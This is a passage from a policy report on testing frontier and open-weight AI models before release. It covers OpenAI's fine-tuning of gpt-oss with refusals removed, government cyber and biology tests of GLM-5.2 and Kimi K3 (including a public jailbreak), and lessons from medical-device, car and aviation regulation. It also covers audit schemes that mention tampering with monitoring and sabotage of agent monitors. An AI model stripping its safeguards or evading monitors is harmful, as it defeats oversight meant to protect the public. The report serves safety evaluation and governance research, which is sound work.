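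OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the test was meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

For biology, the team removed the refusals, trained the model to use a web browser and gave it practice on specialist questions. The altered model did much better on several tasks. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published version scored zero because it refused, while the altered one beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's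 own tests than o3, a hosted model that the company rated below High, and scored lower than o3 on the rest.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team used 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, and the model's score on harder puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every version failed every time unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Most of its mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

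OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. The team also found that, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level. The team had not given those models the same training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The study has weaknesses that a government tester would share. The training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. A test before publication also has to allow for attackers who will apply newer methods to the same weights. A developer that underestimates a hosted model can correct the mistake later, but with an open model it needs to leave a margin for error. The margin here was not large. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

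Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each model only by what it adds to existing open ones. A series of releases, like a series of small updates to a single model, could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out, so a fixed upper limit is needed too.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have mostly tested Chinese open models after publication. The Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. Its report is dated 8 July, 22 days after publication.

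CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for the hosted Claude Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards off.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill but state no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, unlike OpenAI in its tests of gpt-oss, and treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

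Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers assessed the model in between and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

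The two agencies could not have stopped publication, and Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. But the case shows that officials can learn something about a foreign model before its weights spread, even if the developer has not applied for testing. They can do so as long as the developer offers the hosted version first and testers can start at once.

### Months behind the frontier

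The distance between open and closed models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. CAISI estimates it by treating models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It can then look for the earlier American model with about the same ability as a new Chinese one and count the months between their releases.

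| Open model | What the tester measured | Tester | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | DeepSeek | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
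| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long network attacks | AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two rows on DeepSeek's overall ability differ because the company chose its own benchmarks. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included tests that developers could not have seen. CAISI's figure of eight months is more trustworthy, though it is an average over several subjects.

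UK AISI puts open models' lag in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because that result comes from fewer tests. UK AISI also did little to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

When closed models are improving quickly, a lag of only months can still mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's figures for April, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

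The results for GLM-5.2 are still cause for concern. On the short tasks, it roughly matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had found that gpt-oss, another open model, was well below that level.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which by the company's own figures beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Fable 5 had come out only nine weeks earlier. But GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, and DeepSeek's example is a reason to be cautious about developers' own comparisons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but it cites the tests of Kimi K3 to suggest that the alarm may be exaggerated. Kimi K3 is an older, weaker model,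 so those tests don't settle the question for GLM-5.3. OpenAI has also released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since then, so the gap may have widened again.

### What American and European rules cover

Axios reported that the American framework, as officials presented it to companies on 4 August, covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which excluded open-weight models. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) confirmed the exclusion the same day. CAISI could still download and test open-weight models after their publication, as it had with GLM-5.2.

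Nine days later, the White House was reportedly preparing to change its position. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), relying on a WIRED story, reported that the framework could include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework was unpublished, so outsiders could not check whether officials had made the change.

The EU's AI Act partly exempts providers that publish a model's weights, with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption does not apply, and the provider has the same duties as if the model were closed.

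This division is reasonable because it spares small projects and keeps the most capable models under the law. The law also applies to foreign companies that supply their models in Europe. But the Commission's power to order a withdrawal is much less effective for an open model, because the provider can take down its download page but cannot delete the copies people already have.

### How governments and developers could respond

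A developer could test the original model once, before publication, assuming that someone will remove its safeguards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. This is simpler than testing a hosted model because the developer does not need to examine filters that will not accompany the weights. One good test also covers many altered copies, since it estimates how capable retraining could make them. But the work is expensive and needs specialist staff, so small developers would need help from a government laboratory. Foreign developers could also decline to do it.

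Exempting models below a capability threshold would keep most publishers out of the process. If a quick set of standard tests showed that a model was well below any dangerous level, its developer could publish it without waiting. The threshold should be absolute, for the reason Wallace and colleagues give, although officials could still consider equally capable models that are already public.

Z.ai has tried publishing in stages. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on security controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. The company reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, so early access could help the people responsible for fixing them. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would lose control of how people used and modified the model once it published the weights. Publishing weights can't be undone, unlike the stages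 of a hosted release, so it would be safer to make that step depend on test results than on a date.

A law could also require platforms such as Hugging Face to record who uploaded a large model, which original it came from and whether anyone had tested it, and to remove any version that a regulator had found dangerous. These rules would slow the spread of dangerous versions but not stop it, since people can share files directly. Companies that rent out computing power are a stronger point of control for the largest models, which need several expensive chips to run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

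In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, Axios reported. Such an order would give hosts a strong reason to test the models without requiring anything of the foreign developer. It would also make hosting riskier for small firms, and it would not affect someone who ran a model on private machines.

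Finally, a government can accept that dangerous abilities will spread and use the months before open models catch up to prepare. Suppose a closed model reveals many software flaws, and defenders repair half of the remaining ones every 60 days. If an open model with the same skill arrives after ten months, about 3% of the flaws remain for attackers to use, compared with 9% after seven months and 25% after four. A two-week delay in publication, like the one Z.ai announced, would reduce that 25% to about 21%.

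The estimate assumes that defenders have access to the closed model and enough staff to act on what it finds. It also applies only to dangers that people can fix. A software flaw is gone once everyone has installed the update, but no update can remove the threat of a new pathogen. Better vaccines, screening of DNA orders and disease surveillance would help, but they take years to build, and open models are only months behind closed ones. For biological risks, preparation is therefore a weak substitute for testing the weights before anyone can download them.

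## How medical devices, cars and aircraft handle software changes

Supporters of testing AI models before release reject the argument from software development that such testing suits only products that stay the same. They say regulators already examine medical devices, cars and aircraft whose software changes after sale. In the United States, the FDA can approve some changes to a device in advance. European authorities check how a carmaker manages its updates, and aviation regulators demand more evidence about software whose failure could kill people.

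All of these methods rely on something that stays fixed while the software changes, whether the product's purpose, a known list of ways it can fail, or a measurable level of performance. How much AI regulators can borrow from them depends on whether a general-purpose model has anything similar.

### When a changed device needs a new review

The FDA classifies software that helps diagnose or treat disease, including AI that reads scans, as a medical device. It had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring such devices after release. About 96% of AI devices went through 510(k) clearance, according to *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026). For this clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Kim thinks this standard is incompatible with machine learning and lets poorly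 tested products through. The device rules are therefore a better example of handling changes than of testing a new kind of product.

A cleared device needs a new submission if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" (FDA, 2024). A major change in the device's intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for, also requires one. The test is stricter for the riskiest devices, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a submission.

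A device maker can judge a change against the device's declared purpose, and the FDA publishes guidance on how to do so. AI developers have neither a declared purpose nor comparable guidance to use when they decide whether a model is "substantially modified" under California's SB 53.

The FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, with a median wait of 142 days after submission, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*. That wait is roughly twice the usual gap between OpenAI's flagship models, so reviewing every significant update at the FDA's pace would end frequent updates.

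### Approving changes in advance

In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

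- A description of the planned changes. It explains how often the manufacturer will make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version.
- A test protocol. It sets out which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, what result counts as a pass, and how the update will reach users.
- An impact assessment. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

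The FDA suggests detailed questions for the protocol, such as how the manufacturer will keep the test cases away from the people training the model and when it will return devices to an earlier version. The impact assessment compares each changed version with the original device as well as the version before it. This should prevent the kind of slow decline that Heron, the hypothetical AI model, went through.

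Plans are optional. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific, testable changes. Each must keep the device within its intended use. If a change passes its tests, the manufacturer records it and releases the update. A manufacturer that departs from the protocol, or whose change fails, will probably need a new submission.

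The guidance includes hypothetical examples of changes on both sides of the line:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with nearly the same share of emergencies caught | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use with more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | A version for patients instead of clinicians |
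| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients on whom data used to be scarce | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | Catching more misplaced tubes on chest X-rays | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |

The new collapsed-lung function is as accurate as the original function, but it still needs a submission because it gives the device another use. The monitor example is more instructive for AI. The manufacturer retrains the monitor to catch more emergencies and finds that it can now predict them too. Hospitals have little reason to rely on this ability until the manufacturer advertises it, but when a general-purpose model gains an unexpected ability, any user can try it on the day of the update.

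The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems it classes as high-risk, which are separate from general-purpose models. Changes that the provider defined during the first assessment do not require a new one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them.

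### A lung-scan tool, before and after

Fibresolve shows how such a plan works. The tool reads chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how the second version performed under that plan.

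The original model used only the scan. The update adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung-capacity figure is missing, the tool uses the original model instead.

The plan required the update to meet the same accuracy minimums as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool correctly rules out. The update also could be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either measure, after allowing for chance.

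Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease:

| | Original | Update | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The interval is the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. For sensitivity, its lower end is −1.2, which is above the limit of −10, so the update passed. An update with an interval from −11 to +1 would have failed despite an average loss of only five points, because the true loss could have been larger than the 10 points the plan allowed.

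The test supports only the conclusion that the update is not much worse than the original. The gains amount to three patients in each group and could be due to chance. The ten-point margin is also generous, given that the original found only 41% of cases. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a company that reused those patients for every update might gradually fit its model to them. Some of the study's authors work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

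Even so, the regulator and the company could agree on a pass mark in advance because the tool does one job. It can make two kinds of mistake, and the team could count both because doctors had firmly diagnosed each patient, using tissue samples in about 95% of cases. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and many of them have no agreed list of right answers. Tests for particular dangers come closest to having one, since a model either breaks into a simulated network or doesn't.

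### How often device makers use the system

In *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues traced updates to 416 AI devices through FDA records up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of the devices, or 24%, but reported retraining only six of them on new data. More than half of the updated devices gained an additional task. The median time from one authorisation to the next was 17 months. Wu and colleagues estimate that 20% of devices get an update within two years and 35% within seven, after allowing for newer devices having had less time to change.

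These products hardly change by the standards of frontier models. The study can't show that the rules are the reason, because retraining also costs money and companies may earn more from new features than from retraining. It also misses changes too small to appear in FDA records. But critics can reasonably say that the FDA has had little practice with products that change every few weeks.

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment to show why retrained models need to be checked. They trained models to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays from three hospitals, then retrained each on 5,000 cases from another hospital. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model trained on X-rays from a government hospital in Maryland scored 0.645 on X-rays from a Boston hospital. After it was retrained on Boston cases, its Boston score rose to 0.883, but its Maryland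 score fell from 0.835 to 0.691.

The other combinations followed the same pattern. On average, models gained 0.075 at the new hospital and lost 0.176 at the old one. Mixing old cases with the new ones might reduce the loss. Still, a developer who tested only for the intended improvement would have missed the damage, much as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o.

Change control plans are meant to make retraining easier, but few manufacturers use them. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. For 72% of the plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), public documents mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment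 and a way to notify users.

Use may be growing, since Innolitics found plans in 30 of the 295 devices cleared in 2025, or 10%. The researchers could not identify what keeps manufacturers from using them. One plausible reason is that a company has to know its future changes well enough to write them down and test them, and a company that updates a device every year or two gains little from that work.

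Review before release has not prevented faults in AI medical devices. Of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled a total of 182 times, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. A device's performance can also decline as patients and equipment change, and *AEGIS* notes that manufacturers don't have to report gradual decline to the FDA.

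Coleman and Pencina (2025) conclude in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that testing before sale is necessary but not sufficient. For devices that adapt to new data, they suggest repeating the original test at intervals that grow longer as results hold steady. An AI regulator could likewise retest a model soon after launch, then less often if its results didn't change.

### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

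Before change control plans became law, the FDA tried a more ambitious way to handle frequent updates. In 2017 it began a pilot to test whether a software company with a record of careful work could get lighter reviews of its products. The FDA would appraise the company in advance and then monitor figures such as complaints, defects and rollbacks.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the agency ended the pilot in September 2022, and much of the trouble was legal. An agency that wants the same information from ten or more parties needs approval from the White House budget office, so the FDA enrolled only nine companies. It also limited the pilot to a route for new types of device, which left few products to try it on. Any special conditions it set for one of those products would have applied to equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot.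 The FDA also had no power to require participants to provide extra information.

The FDA concluded that it would need a new law. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) cites an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and who felt vindicated.

Some of the problems would have remained even with a better law. The FDA began its appraisals without fixed criteria because it did not want to restrict the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It also found that appraising a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were especially valuable for new or high-risk devices. An appraisal could spare a company from describing its engineering methods for each product, but a well-run company can still make a device that misreads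 scans. The same difficulty applies to proposals to oversee AI developers instead of individual models.

### Updates to cars

A carmaker can change how a car drives by updating its software remotely. In May 2018, the magazine Consumer Reports found that a Tesla Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Tesla updated the braking software remotely, and within about a week the magazine measured a stopping distance of 133 feet. An update could also make the stopping distance longer.

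Europe, Japan and many other countries require each type of car to be approved before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 156, which governments agreed in 2020, extends this system to software. A manufacturer must first get a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound process for managing updates. It must then check whether each update affects any approved system, such as brakes or steering. If so, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

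Regulation 156 also requires the software behind each approved system to have an identification number that changes if an update affects the approval, so an inspector can match a car's software to the version the authority approved. None of the nine AI providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard let outsiders do this with a model. If an update sent over the air fails to install, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

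The manufacturer is still the first to judge whether an update matters, as AI developers are under the state laws. In the manufacturer's case, though, an outside authority has examined the process for making that judgement and can withdraw the certificate.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a car or an update before release. If a safety defect appears, the company must recall the vehicles, though the repair may be another software update.

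In October 2020, Tesla gave some cars a feature that let them roll slowly through certain stop signs. It recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 to remove the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused, but if an authority had needed to approve the update, it would probably have asked why the cars were breaking traffic law.

A larger recall in December 2023 covered about two million Teslas, because the Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent out new warnings and checks. In April 2024, after further crashes, the federal safety agency opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked.

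Comparing crash rates would not show which system is better, because roads, cars and driving habits differ too much. The examples do suggest that both systems work best when a product has a stable purpose and engineers can measure its performance directly, as they can measure a car's stopping distance on a track. It is much harder to measure whether a driver will stay alert while Autopilot steers, because that depends on how people behave over months of use, and testing a general-purpose AI model is closer to this problem than to testing brakes.

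### Evidence in proportion to the danger

Aviation regulators begin with the worst thing a system could do if it failed. The software standard used for airliners, DO-178C, then sets the amount of work needed to show that the software is fit to fly:

| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Required objectives | Most frequent acceptable failure of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | A | 71 | About once in a billion flight hours |
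| Hazardous | B | 69 | About once in ten million |
| Major | C | 62 | About once in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 26 | More often than once in 100,000 |
| None | E | 0 | No limit |

Nobody can prove by flying that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Being 95% confident of that would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight by a fleet of 10,000 aircraft.

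Regulators rely instead on how engineers built the software. The developer must link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone who did not write the code must do many of the checks. When the software changes, the developer works out which evidence is no longer valid and produces it again.

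AI developers also can't run a test long enough to rule out rare disasters. They can't trace behavior to its source instead, as an aircraft engineer can with the lines of code that control a flap, because nobody can identify the weights that make a model refuse to discuss a pathogen. Some of the software around the model, such as the code that limits an agent's permissions, could meet a standard that requires this kind of tracing.

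The principle that more dangerous changes should require more evidence is easier to borrow. A regulator could require little evidence for an update that changes a model's tone and a great deal for one that lets the model control other companies' computers. To set these requirements, the regulator would need to know in advance the worst outcome each update could cause. Aircraft engineers have a fairly settled list of possible failures from decades of accident investigations, while AI developers are only starting to compile theirs.

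### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, showed how this system can fail. The crashes killed 346 people, and in both, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when it detected both a steep angle to the airflow and a strong g-force, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version no longer needed the g-force signal and could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It relied on a single sensor and could act again if that sensor still gave a high reading.

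Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, that fault also set off several other alarms, which made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

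An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that nobody had adequately reviewed and updated the assumptions as the design changed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was poorly placed to notice this, because by late 2016 it had delegated about 87% of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing staff. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers did not.

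Boeing's failure was to give the software more power without raising its danger rating. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, because regulators have relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became very safe. An AI regulator would also have to rely on developers, since they know their models best. An AI developer could repeat Boeing's mistake by giving a model new tools based on a test done without them. It could also assume that a person will catch an agent's errors, without testing whether people do so when the agent is fast and several things go wrong at once.

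When the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and could act only once each time they showed a steep angle. Congress also required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS and later changes to them. A comparable rule for AI would require developers to report any change that gives a model more power to act.

### A change control plan for a frontier model

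Suppose that a regulator had to approve Heron before its release in January, and that the developer submitted a change control plan with it. The plan might read like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New standing instructions, compressed copies, and fine-tuning that uses up to 1% of the original training computation |
| Limit on safeguards | Heron must refuse at least 95% of 2,000 private test requests, after allowing for chance |
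| Limit on abilities | Heron may score at most five points above the launch version on cyber and biology tests with safeguards off |
| Release | 1% of users for three days, then everyone, with the earlier version ready to restore |
| Changes that need a new review | New tools, more computing per answer, looser filters and large training runs |

Four of Heron's eight changes that year would be eligible: the bolder instructions, two rounds of fine-tuning and the compressed copy. In February, Heron refuses 96% of the requests. With 2,000 requests, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95.3%, so the update passes. With only 500 requests, that lower bound would be 94.6%, and the update would fail. The March fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate to 94%, so it fails with either number of requests, and the developer has to repair it or ask for a new review.

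The plan for Fibresolve has no equivalent of the limit on Heron's abilities. An update to the lung-scan tool fails if it makes the tool less accurate, but an update to Heron could also fail because it makes the model too capable. Customers want a model that writes and debugs code well, and much of that skill also helps to find security flaws. A more useful update is therefore more likely to fall outside Heron's plan.

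A single refusal rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 test requests ask for help evading DNA screening, and an update makes Heron answer all 40. If nothing else changed, its overall refusal rate would fall only from 98% to 96%, and the update would pass. SecureBio found almost the same fault in an early version of GPT-6.2. The plan would need a separate limit for each danger, just as device makers check important groups of patients separately, but it would still miss any danger that nobody had listed.

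The plan also applies only when the developer changes something. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, Heron becomes more dangerous even though the developer hasn't updated it. The regulator would need a rule for reopening the approval when outside evidence overturns a test result, and the developer would need to keep looking for such evidence. For an open-weight model, even that would come too late, because the plan's final safeguard is to restore the earlier version, and the developer can't do that on copies other people have already downloaded.

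Time may be the biggest obstacle. A device maker can spread the work of writing a plan over years of use, but a frontier developer may replace its flagship model within months. Each new flagship would fall outside the old plan and need a full review. The developer could reuse most of the plan's text, but testers would still have to measure the new model's abilities and refusals before anyone could set new limits.

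## Overseeing the developer instead of each release

A change control plan lasts only as long as the model it covers, and frontier developers replace their flagship models every two or three months. The companies themselves change much more slowly. Some proposals would therefore mainly regulate the developer and its practices, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Inspectors would examine how a company trains, tests, secures and releases all of its models, so regulators would not need to decide whether the latest release counted as a new model.

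### Which companies, and what inspectors would look at

The main argument for this approach comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the government, and later criticised the White House's informal licensing. He now works at OpenAI, one of the companies such rules would cover. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

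Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and a list that short rarely changes.

They prefer to measure spending rather than training computation, partly because computation can be a poor guide to a model's ability. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI's o1, released the same month, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to using more computation on each answer. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A law would also have to specify which computation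 counts when a developer restarts a failed run from a checkpoint or uses one model to write training data for another.

Inspectors would look at training, safety testing, security and the use of models inside the company. Some of the risks they would find aren't specific to any one model. A foreign state might steal the idea behind a better training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge about making pathogens and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model alone might not reveal that the two could be dangerous together.

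The approach suits rapid releases because reports are due at regular intervals rather than with each release. A covered company would disclose whether any model it was training, storing or deploying had shown major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and how it had checked. Under such a rule, Ball and Ramakrishnan write, it would not matter legally where one model ends and another begins.

A company that reports on a schedule might also have to disclose, between reports, any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Somebody still has to judge what is substantial, just as they do under rules that decide when an updated model needs a new test. But a wrong judgement matters less here, because the next scheduled report would have to cover the change anyway.

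Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas nothing a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory makes it riskier. The comparison works well for hosted models, which depend every day on the developer's filters, monitoring and security. An open-weight model is more like the drug, since nothing the developer does later changes the copies people already have.

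A regulator that oversees the company still has to decide how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure to something like nuclear regulation, in which each plant needs an operating licence and inspectors visit continually. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. Both supporters and opponents of an approval regime could therefore support entity-based regulation.

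California's SB 53 already combines oversight of the developer with oversight of each release. It requires a developer to review its safety framework every year and to publish a report before it releases or modifies a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

### Four levels of audit

Entity-based rules need someone to check whether companies follow them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside auditors could do this. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's dozens of contributors, though not every contributor endorses every claim. Several other contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a larger market for audits.

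According to the paper, an audit can be accurate and still mislead. Auditors may examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal one. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe together, and a company may guard its public service well but its model weights poorly. To avoid these mistakes, auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of how the company uses its chips, for example, could reveal a large undisclosed training run.

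Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
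| AAL-2 | Months | Models with all safeguards removed; samples of training logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in whatever they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All weights and training data; any process or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
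| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. SecureBio had broadly this level of access when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, though only for biology. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests and use statistical patterns in the model's answers to check that customers are using the model they audited.

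At AAL-3, auditors have the authority to examine anything, and someone other than the developer must pay them. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant to work even if a company with great resources tries to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

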